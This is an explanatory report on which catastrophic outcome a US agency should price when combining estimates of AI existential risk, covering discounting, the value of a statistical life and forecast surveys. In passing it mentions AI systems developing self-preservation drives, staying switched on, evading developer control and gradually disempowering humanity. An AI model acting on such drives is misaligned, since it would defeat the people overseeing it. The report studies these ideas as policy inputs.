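# Choosing the catastrophic outcome to price when combining AI risk estimates for a federal cost-benefit analysis

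## What a federal cost-benefit analysis needs to know about a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes a disaster that threatens most or all of humanity. Researchers, forecasters and people who build AI systems have estimated that chance, but their estimates refer to different disasters. Some give the probability that every human dies. Others give the probability that a billion people die, that a tenth of everyone alive dies, or that humanity survives but permanently loses the power to decide its own future. A US agency that wants to weigh the cost of an AI rule against the harm the rule might prevent has to put that harm in dollars. To do so, it must first choose an endpoint, which is the outcome whose probability it takes from the estimates and whose loss it then prices.

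### What agencies must show

A regulatory impact analysis is the study of costs and benefits that a US agency prepares for a major rule. The requirement comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. Agencies must determine the costs and benefits of every "significant" rule and do a fuller analysis of any "economically significant" one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010). *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), defines a rule as economically significant if it would have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or would materially harm such things as a sector of the economy, jobs or public health. OIRA is the part of the White House budget office, the Office of Management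 and Budget (OMB), that reviews draft rules. A rule that forced the largest AI developers to change how they train or release their systems would very likely cross the $100 million line.

After the analysis, an agency may adopt the rule only if it can give reasons for concluding that the benefits justify the costs. "Justify" is looser than "exceed" and leaves some room for benefits that nobody has been able to price.

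This order has survived changes of administration, and OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) tells agencies that it remains the primary order on regulatory planning and review. Agencies that Congress set up to be independent of the president, such as the Federal Trade Commission, used to be outside the review. Under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), they now send their draft rules to OIRA too. Almost any federal regulator could therefore have to decide how to price an AI catastrophe.

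*Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025) added a second test. It directs agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new regulation's costs with the savings. Because the cap applies only to costs, an agency still has to find the offsets or obtain a waiver no matter how large a benefit it calculates from a smaller chance of catastrophe, unless the rule falls under one of the order's exceptions, which include regulations on national security functions.

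### Circular A-4, withdrawn and restored

OMB's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, dates from September 2003. In it, OMB asks agencies to express benefits and costs in dollars whenever possible, since a common unit lets officials compare options that differ in many ways at once. Under the 2003 text, a complete analysis also discusses effects the agency could not quantify. The agency should report a count for effects it can count but not price, and describe those it cannot count, using professional judgement about how much they matter. It can also use break-even analysis to work out how large an unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs.

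Costs often come years before benefits, so analysts convert both to present values by discounting. At an annual rate *r*, a dollar *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars today. In the 2003 text, OMB also told agencies to run this calculation twice, at 3% and at 7%. The lower rate represents how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and the higher one represents what private capital earns before tax. A dollar of benefit thirty years away is worth about 41 cents today at 3% and about 13 cents at 7%.

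These instructions were out of force for a little over a year. President Biden ordered an overhaul of regulatory review in 2023, and OMB (2023) announced a revised Circular A-4 that November. The new version dropped the 7% discount rate. OMB had proposed a rate of 1.7% in its April draft and settled on 2.0% (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the rate was 2.0% for effects up to 2079 and declined gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. The revision also gave agencies more scope to count effects outside the United States.

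On 31 January 2025, Trump directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and its appendices and to reinstate the September 2003 text. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same for a companion circular on discount rates, restoring the 1992 edition, which had lowered OMB's default rate from 10% to 7%. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, told E&E News in *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* that the 2023 changes had "politicized regulatory analysis". The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* lists them among several improvements that the new administration discarded. An agency writing an analysis today would work from the 2003 text.

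### The price of a small risk

Most of the benefit of a safety rule comes from preventing deaths. Agencies value those prevented deaths using the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The name can mislead, because the VSL is the total people would pay for many small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for each of 1,000 people. On average it would prevent one death, although nobody can say whose. If each person would pay $13,700 for that cut, the VSL is $13.7 million.

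One expected death can come from different combinations of population size and individual risk. In a Congressional Research Service example, 100,000 people would each pay $50 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, which yields a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million. A rule that eliminated the same risk for 500,000 people would save five statistical lives.

Researchers estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by surveying them or by looking at their behaviour, most often at how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs than in safe ones. In its 2003 circular, OMB preferred willingness to pay over measures such as lost earnings, partly because it includes pain and suffering as well as income. OMB also warned that the figure describes small risks and does not apply to very large changes in one person's risk, which makes it hard to use for human extinction.

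OMB does not impose a single VSL, so departments set their own. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) uses $13.7 million for analyses with a base year of 2024, up from $9.1 million in 2012. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, adopts $14.1 million for deaths avoided in 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. That range is much wider than the gap between the two departments' central figures. It is based on a review of published studies whose usable values ran from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. Kearsley adjusts those values for inflation and real income growth, and assumes that the VSL will keep rising by 1.117% a year, to $15.6 million in 2035.

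Federal agencies do not adjust the value of a statistical life (VSL) for age. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing older people's statistical lives 37% lower in one of its analyses, but it dropped the adjustment after critics named it the "senior death discount". OMB told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age, and Congress barred spending on analyses that did. An infant and a ninety-year-old therefore count the same, which simplifies the analysis of a disaster that kills people of every age. OMB did encourage agencies to consider showing a second estimate in years of life, and for that purpose Kearsley derives a value of $611,000 per year of life at a 3% discount rate.

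A rule from 2010 shows the whole procedure at an ordinary scale. Congress had required certain railways to install equipment that prevents collisions, and the Federal Railroad Administration had to estimate what this was worth. It predicted that the rule would cut deaths and injuries from such accidents by more than half, and it used a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that the deaths avoided over twenty years were valued at between $175 million and $269 million. The agency priced injuries as percentages of a VSL, which added between $133 million and $204 million. An agency could cite this as a precedent for using a fraction of a VSL to price a grave loss that leaves its victims alive.

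### The formula and the running example

Stripped to its parts, the calculation for a catastrophe is one multiplication:

**benefit = reduction in probability × deaths if the event happens × VSL × discount factor**

If the event is the death of every American, roughly 340 million people, the loss at the Transportation figure is 340 million × $13.7 million, or about $4.66 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). A rule that cut the chance of this event by 0.1 percentage point, say from 5% to 4.9%, would therefore be worth about $4.66 trillion before discounting. With the Health Department's low and high values, the same cut would be worth $2.24 trillion to $7.31 trillion. The 0.1 point is illustrative, chosen because it is easy to scale, and nobody has shown that any particular rule would lower the chance by that much. The example counts only Americans, in line with the 2003 circular's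 focus on effects on US citizens and residents.

Discounting can change the result by more than that. The table gives the present value of the same 0.1-point cut, in trillions of dollars, depending on when the disaster would otherwise have happened.

| Timing of the avoided disaster | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| In 10 years | 3.47 | 2.37 |
| In 30 years | 1.92 | 0.61 |
| In 50 years | 1.06 | 0.16 |
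| Equally likely in each of the next 75 years | 1.84 | 0.88 |

At fifty years, the benefit is almost seven times as large under the lower official discount rate as under the higher one. Under the 2023 circular's 2.0%, the thirty-year figure would have been $2.57 trillion. A VSL that grows with incomes offsets some of the discounting. If the agency raised it by 1.117% a year, as the Health Department does, the ten-year figure at 3% would be about $3.87 trillion instead of $3.47 trillion. The table includes the last row because forecasters often state a risk over a long period, such as the rest of the century, without saying when in that period the disaster would come, so an agency has to supply the dates itself.

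Regulatory economists know the VSL and the discount rate well, and an agency can take both from official documents. The endpoint affects the first two terms and directly determines the second, the number of American deaths. If the endpoint is the death of everyone, that number is 340 million. If it is a ten-percent catastrophe, an event in which at least 10% of humans alive die within five years, the number is at least 34 million, assuming Americans die in proportion, and cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage point is worth at least $466 billion. The value may be much higher, because "at least 10%" includes events that kill half of humanity or everyone. If the endpoint is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, the deaths could be zero. The formula then gives a benefit of zero whatever the probability, unless someone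 replaces deaths with another quantity.

Once the second term is fixed, only some probability estimates can be used for the first. If an analyst multiplies a survey's median probability for the ten-percent catastrophe by 340 million deaths, the result could be up to ten times too large. Treating a probability of extinction as the whole risk is the opposite mistake, because it leaves out disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people but not everyone. Either error would be hard to spot in a finished analysis, where the reader sees a percentage and a dollar figure and has no particular reason to ask whether they describe the same event. An analyst can combine several endpoints by applying the formula to each and adding the results, provided no event is counted twice.

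Even a matching estimate is not enough for the first term, because the formula calls for a *reduction* in probability and most people who state a risk of catastrophe are stating its level. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has not estimated how far a licensing rule or a testing requirement would lower it. The 0.1-point reduction in the running example would remove a fiftieth of that person's risk, but a fifth of the risk for someone whose estimate is 0.5%. The agency needs separate evidence of the rule's effect on the same endpoint, since a measure that makes mass-casualty attacks with AI-designed pathogens less likely might do very little about a gradual loss of human control.

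An agency pricing a catastrophe could count only the deaths of people now alive, which is closest to what agencies do for railways and drinking water. For extinction, it could also count the loss of the people who would never be born and what they would have done. Some would also put a price on permanent disempowerment, although its victims survive. Others would present officials with several endpoints, each with its own probability and loss, rather than choose one.

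## What the existing AI risk estimates measure

An agency needs a published probability that matches the outcome it chooses to price. Estimates for AI catastrophe range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, partly because people disagree about the danger and partly because they are estimating different events, by different dates, with different assumptions about government action. A percentage reported alone doesn't show these differences.

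### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the group now called the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which more than 200 people spent four months forecasting large disasters. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. Participants gave separate probabilities for a ten-percent catastrophe and for extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Because it covers both outcomes, the tournament is more useful to an agency than most later surveys. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a forum post by someone who had analysed the tournament's data, lists the forecasts for both outcomes when AI is the cause.

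| Endpoint and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-percent catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ten-percent catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Ten percent of today's world population is a little over 800 million people, so the first two rows come close to a question about a billion deaths.

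The AI experts' probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times as high for 2030. The groups differed most about the near future, which is discounted least, so discounting widens the gap between the benefits calculated from their estimates. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, the eightfold gap grows to about elevenfold at a 3% discount rate and about eighteenfold at 7%.

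*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports 95% confidence intervals for the extinction forecasts to 2100. The interval is 0.10% to 0.75% for the 88 superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. The experts' interval is wider because the tournament had only 59 specialists across AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The median forecast of AI extinction was 2% among the nuclear and biology experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk.

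These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. FRI used the ten-percent endpoint again in late spring 2026, when it asked experts and forecasters how likely an AI disaster was to kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article republished by the Greek site Insider.gr (2026). According to the article, AI will probably not kill everyone, but the odds remain worryingly high. An agency that wanted estimates for the tournament's endpoint from people who had seen recent AI systems would start with that survey.

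It would also have to check the form of each FRI question. In one survey, FRI asked members of LEAP, its standing panel of experts, what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as the probability of that scenario and corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two quantities can differ a good deal, because someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

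### The AI Impacts surveys

Many of the figures in public debate come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

The survey included three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one, chosen at random. The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

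| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three versions combine two outcomes, human extinction and survival without power, and respondents decided for themselves which losses of power were "similarly" severe. The 14.4% in the last row is a mean probability for both outcomes together, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, describes it as the mean "extinction risk" within 100 years.

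The mean answer to the general version is also about three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. An analyst who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since the benefit formula is linear in probability. The median is safer if some of the high answers are careless. Either choice is defensible, but the tournament figures are medians, so an analyst should compare them with the 5% median in the table, not the 16.2% mean.

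Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that AI Impacts paid participants, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an excess of committed worriers cannot explain the headline figure. This answers the charge of bias, but the forecasts could still be inaccurate, and Grace herself sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

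AI Impacts asked researchers the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Czech technology site Smartmania reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers, with roughly a tenth of those contacted responding (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Smartmania mentions no deadline or particular cause, so the closest match from 2023 is the general version of the question, which had a median of 5%.

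The mean rose by less than two percentage points, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed than the doubling of the median. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version already gave 10% or more, so an increase of a few percentage points in that share would have been enough to move the median to 10%.

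### How far wording moves the answers

The 2023 results also show that respondents' estimates depended only loosely on the event described. Extinction through human inability to control AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the broader event. Yet the group asked about the narrower event gave a higher mean estimate, 19.4% against 16.2%. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap with samples of this size. The mention of lost control may have brought to mind a scenario that the general wording did not.

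Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of the five, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is well below the 14% to 19% means on the direct questions, although the category seems at least as broad. Respondents may have given it a lower probability because the five numbers had to add up to 100%.

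Answers to the two formats also changed differently between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. An agency tracking only the first question would have concluded that researchers had become much less worried.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

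The way a question is asked can change estimates of small probabilities enormously. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger and others, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Suppose a rule removes a tenth of the extinction risk. Using the figures in the running example, the rule is worth about $23 trillion before discounting if the risk is 5%, but about $23 million if the risk is a million times smaller.

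Grace and colleagues think examples of rare events might lower AI researchers' answers less than the average graduate's, because researchers are more used to numbers. They also find that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave a higher median estimate, 9% against 5%, so they doubt the examples would lower researchers' answers radically. Nobody has tested this by giving researchers the examples.

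### Single numbers and the word "doom"

Many of the best-known estimates are one person's judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals at odds with human interests, at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and permanent global tyranny. This definition excludes a disaster that kills half of humanity if the survivors eventually recover, though an agency counting deaths would rank such a disaster among the largest possible losses.

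Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the probability that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, the probability that AI would be the cause of such a fall, and the probability that such an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the three gives a probability of near-extinction from AI. A 95% loss would leave about 400 million people alive, which is a very different outcome from extinction as the tournament defines it, with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

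Estimates of "p(doom)" are harder to compare because the term is looser. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, is listed at 10% to 20%. "Doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, according to the same work, and the list does not show which meaning each person used.

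Statements from 2026 are often more specific. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to a chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", which would move the deadline several years earlier.

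*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two other estimates alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because the estimates don't share a time frame or conditions, the average of the three would not be the probability of any defined event.

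Williams's condition matters because a regulatory impact analysis compares the world with a rule to a baseline, the world without it. Most forecasters give an unconditional number, which includes their guess about whether governments will act. A forecaster may report a low risk because they expect strict regulation, and an agency that used that figure as its baseline would undervalue the regulation. A forecast that assumes no regulation at all would lead the agency to overvalue the rule, since other laws would remain in force without it.

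### Why experts disagree, and what other surveys add

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, to find the beliefs behind estimates of AI risk. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

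Respondents also differed in their familiarity with the safety literature. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

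Only 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. Respondents also gave no probabilities, which is a larger limit for an agency. Among them, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. A person can consistently hold both views, but neither can go into the formula.

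Other surveys have the same limit. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 poll in which 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That outcome involves mass deaths, but "plausible" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This shows officials which policy researchers prefer, but that preference could reflect a moderate probability of a terrible outcome or a high probability of a lesser one.

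In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a March 2026 book talk at Harvard the general AI Impacts question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The speaker was Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

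These figures are weak evidence about the size of the risk. People who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title are not a random sample, and the added assumption probably raised their answers too. The survey does show how easily people's answers change. After about an hour of talk and discussion, 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their answers, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them, though ten people are too few to support a conclusion. An agency that gathered its own estimates would have to consider what its respondents had read and heard beforehand.

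The newest results come from language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, sent the general AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median output was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive.

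That narrow band is not evidence of precision. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included the earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Analysts often pool estimates by giving more weight to those with less statistical spread. If an agency did this, it would count the 241 models more than four times as much as the 1,321 researchers whose opinions they may be repeating. Kauk's study is better evidence of what chatbots tell people about the risk than of the risk itself.

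### The forecasters' record on AI progress

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the same kinds of people have also made forecasts of AI progress, some of which can now be checked. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, more than a decade before Metaculus forecasters had expected. FRI later compared the tournament's short-run forecasts with what happened and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists.

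Researchers have also been moving their dates earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The record since 2016 is more mixed. Of the 18 specific tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and later surveys, respondents in 2022 and 2023 put 15 further into the future than respondents in 2016 had.

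A forecaster who underestimated AI progress in mathematics may still be right about extinction, which depends on whether people can control the systems and how they use them. Researchers appear to treat the pace of progress and the risk of extinction as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, their expected date for human-level machines became 13 years earlier, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%.

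The errors about speed still affect a cost-benefit analysis, because they change when a disaster would come. If the danger arrives with the technology, and both come 13 years sooner, the present value of preventing the disaster rises by about 47% at a 3% discount rate and more than doubles at 7%. An agency using the tournament's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 should treat their timing as probably too late, particularly for the superforecasters.

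### The main estimates side by side

The table leaves out the surveys that produced no probability, and Metaculus, whose figures change from day to day.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | One author | 1 in 10 |
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Medians 2.13%; 12% |
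| 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Medians 0.38%; 3% |
| 2023 researcher survey, general version | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 1,321 researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2023 survey, loss-of-control version | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 661 researchers | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 2023 survey, dated version | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 655 researchers | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
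| 2023 survey, five outcomes | "Extremely bad" effect, if machines outperform humans at every task | None | 2,704 researchers | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| December 2024 researcher survey | Extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment | None given | 1,489 researchers | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Harvard event, March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with AI companies largely unimpeded | None | 89 attendees | Median 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
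| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | One researcher | More than 10% |
| Language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 241 models | Median 10%, mean 10.2% |

No row gives the probability of permanent disempowerment alone. Subtracting the AI experts' 3% for extinction from the researchers' 5% for extinction or disempowerment would not give a reliable estimate. Different people gave the two figures, a year apart, in answer to differently worded questions, and the wording effects alone are larger than the two-point difference. An agency that wanted to price disempowerment separately would have to commission a survey with a question about it.

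## Converting estimates of different outcomes into expected deaths

Averaging the estimates in the last table works only if they all refer to the same event. Suppose everyone agrees with the tournament's AI experts, who put the chance of a ten-percent catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%. If three research groups ask people about extinction and one asks about the ten-percent catastrophe, the four results average 5.25%. If three ask about the ten-percent catastrophe and one about extinction, the average is 9.75%, almost twice as high, even though nobody has changed their mind. Neither average is the probability of an outcome that any forecaster considered, so the agency would not know how many deaths to multiply it by.

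Comparisons between forecasters also go wrong when their estimates cover different outcomes. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the 2022 tournament, gives Toby Ord's estimate as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, 16 times the superforecasters' figure for all causes. But Ord's figure, like his 1 in 10 for AI, is for existential catastrophe, which can leave billions of people alive. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about the risks and part from the difference in outcomes, and the two percentages do not show how large each part is.

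### Which outcomes contain which

An analyst can relate estimates of different events after working out how the events overlap, which is easy for extinction and the ten-percent catastrophe. If the population fell from eight billion in 2022 to fewer than 5,000 by 2100, it would shrink by about 17% a year on average. At least a tenth of humanity would have to die within some five-year period, so every extinction before 2100 is also a ten-percent catastrophe by the tournament's definitions. The probability of a ten-percent catastrophe therefore cannot be lower than the probability of extinction, and adding the two would count every extinction twice.

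The five-year limit excludes some slow disasters. A disaster that killed an extra 1.5% of people every year would not kill a tenth of the population within any five-year period, but it would kill more than half within fifty years, ignoring births.

Collapse and disempowerment are harder to convert into expected deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: the death of all humans, the irreversible loss of the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. These can overlap, but none implies another. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction. People live in widely scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. An analyst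 can therefore convert a forecast of collapse into a number of deaths only by assuming how many people would die in it.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route to disempowerment in which institutions hand more and more decisions to automated systems until people can no longer take them back, while remaining numerous and even prosperous. They split the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

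**P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)**

"No recovery" here means that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, and an analyst who leaves that term out assumes it is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in the equation, but the tournament's forecasts can partly fill it in. If the ten-percent event stands for the catastrophe, the AI experts' figures make the first term at least 3%, since extinction rules out recovery, and at most 12%. The last term can't be estimated from these figures.

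In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves also rejects the simple definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction. This matters for estimates that combine outcomes, such as the researchers' 5% median for extinction or disempowerment. If all of that 5% is extinction, expected deaths are 5% of humanity, or about 515 million people at the population projected for 2100. If all of it is disempowerment without killing, expected deaths are zero, and the survey answers don't narrow that range.

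### One threshold event

An agency could avoid much of this conversion by choosing one threshold, such as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and treating everything beyond it as a single event. The analysis would then need one probability and one loss. Forecasters have already estimated the probability of such an event, and officials could explain it in a sentence.

Small differences between thresholds near 10% of the population matter little. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, the forum post that priced the tournament's results, uses projections that imply a world population of about 10.3 billion in 2100. A tenth of that is 1.03 billion, so late in the century, forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people and of one that kills a billion describe nearly the same event.

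An analysis that uses a threshold ignores differences in severity on either side of it. Suppose a rule requiring stockpiles of protective equipment would cut the death toll of a future AI-designed pandemic from 60% of humanity to 30%. The rule would save about three billion people in 2100, but it would get no credit because the threshold event would happen either way. A rule that cut the toll from 11% to 9% would get credit for preventing the whole catastrophe, although it would save only about 200 million people.

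State lawmakers have set their thresholds much lower. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

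New York's RAISE Act, as codified in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds and the same three kinds of conduct. The bill that set this wording, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also excludes falls in share value from property damage.

A tenth of today's world population is about sixteen million times larger than 50 people. The 50-person threshold in California's SB 53 also partly reflects drafting choices, since an earlier State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the bill with a threshold of 100. The lower figure suits these state laws, which determine when a company must assess and report a risk, because lawmakers have reason to require reporting on risks far smaller than a billion deaths.

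SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" would be a very poor endpoint for pricing. A 50% chance of a qualifying incident over some period could mean anything from zero expected deaths, if every such incident only damaged property, to half of humanity, if every one caused extinction. A federal agency will nevertheless see many assessments that use this definition, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of them when they release new models. The agency should not enter a developer's probability of "catastrophic risk" in a calculation that prices the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The definition also fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because it requires a single incident.

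### The severity curve and its bounds

A severity curve gives the probability that at least a share *s* of humanity dies, for every value of *s* from 0 to 1, while a single threshold gives that probability for only one value. The curve never rises as *s* increases, because any event that kills half of humanity also kills at least a tenth. The area under the curve equals the expected share of humanity killed, and multiplying that area by the world population gives expected deaths.

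The tournament supplies two points on this curve. Let *a* be the probability that at least 10% die and *b* the probability of extinction, treating "fewer than 5,000 left" as the death of everyone. Counting only events that kill at least a tenth, the area has two parts. Each of these events kills the first tenth of humanity, which contributes 0.1*a*. Over the remaining nine-tenths of the range, the curve lies somewhere between *b* and *a*, which contributes between 0.9*b* and 0.9*a*. Adding the two parts gives the bounds:

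**b + 0.1(a − b) ≤ expected share killed ≤ a**

Expected deaths reach the lower bound if every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity, and the upper bound if each one kills nearly everyone.

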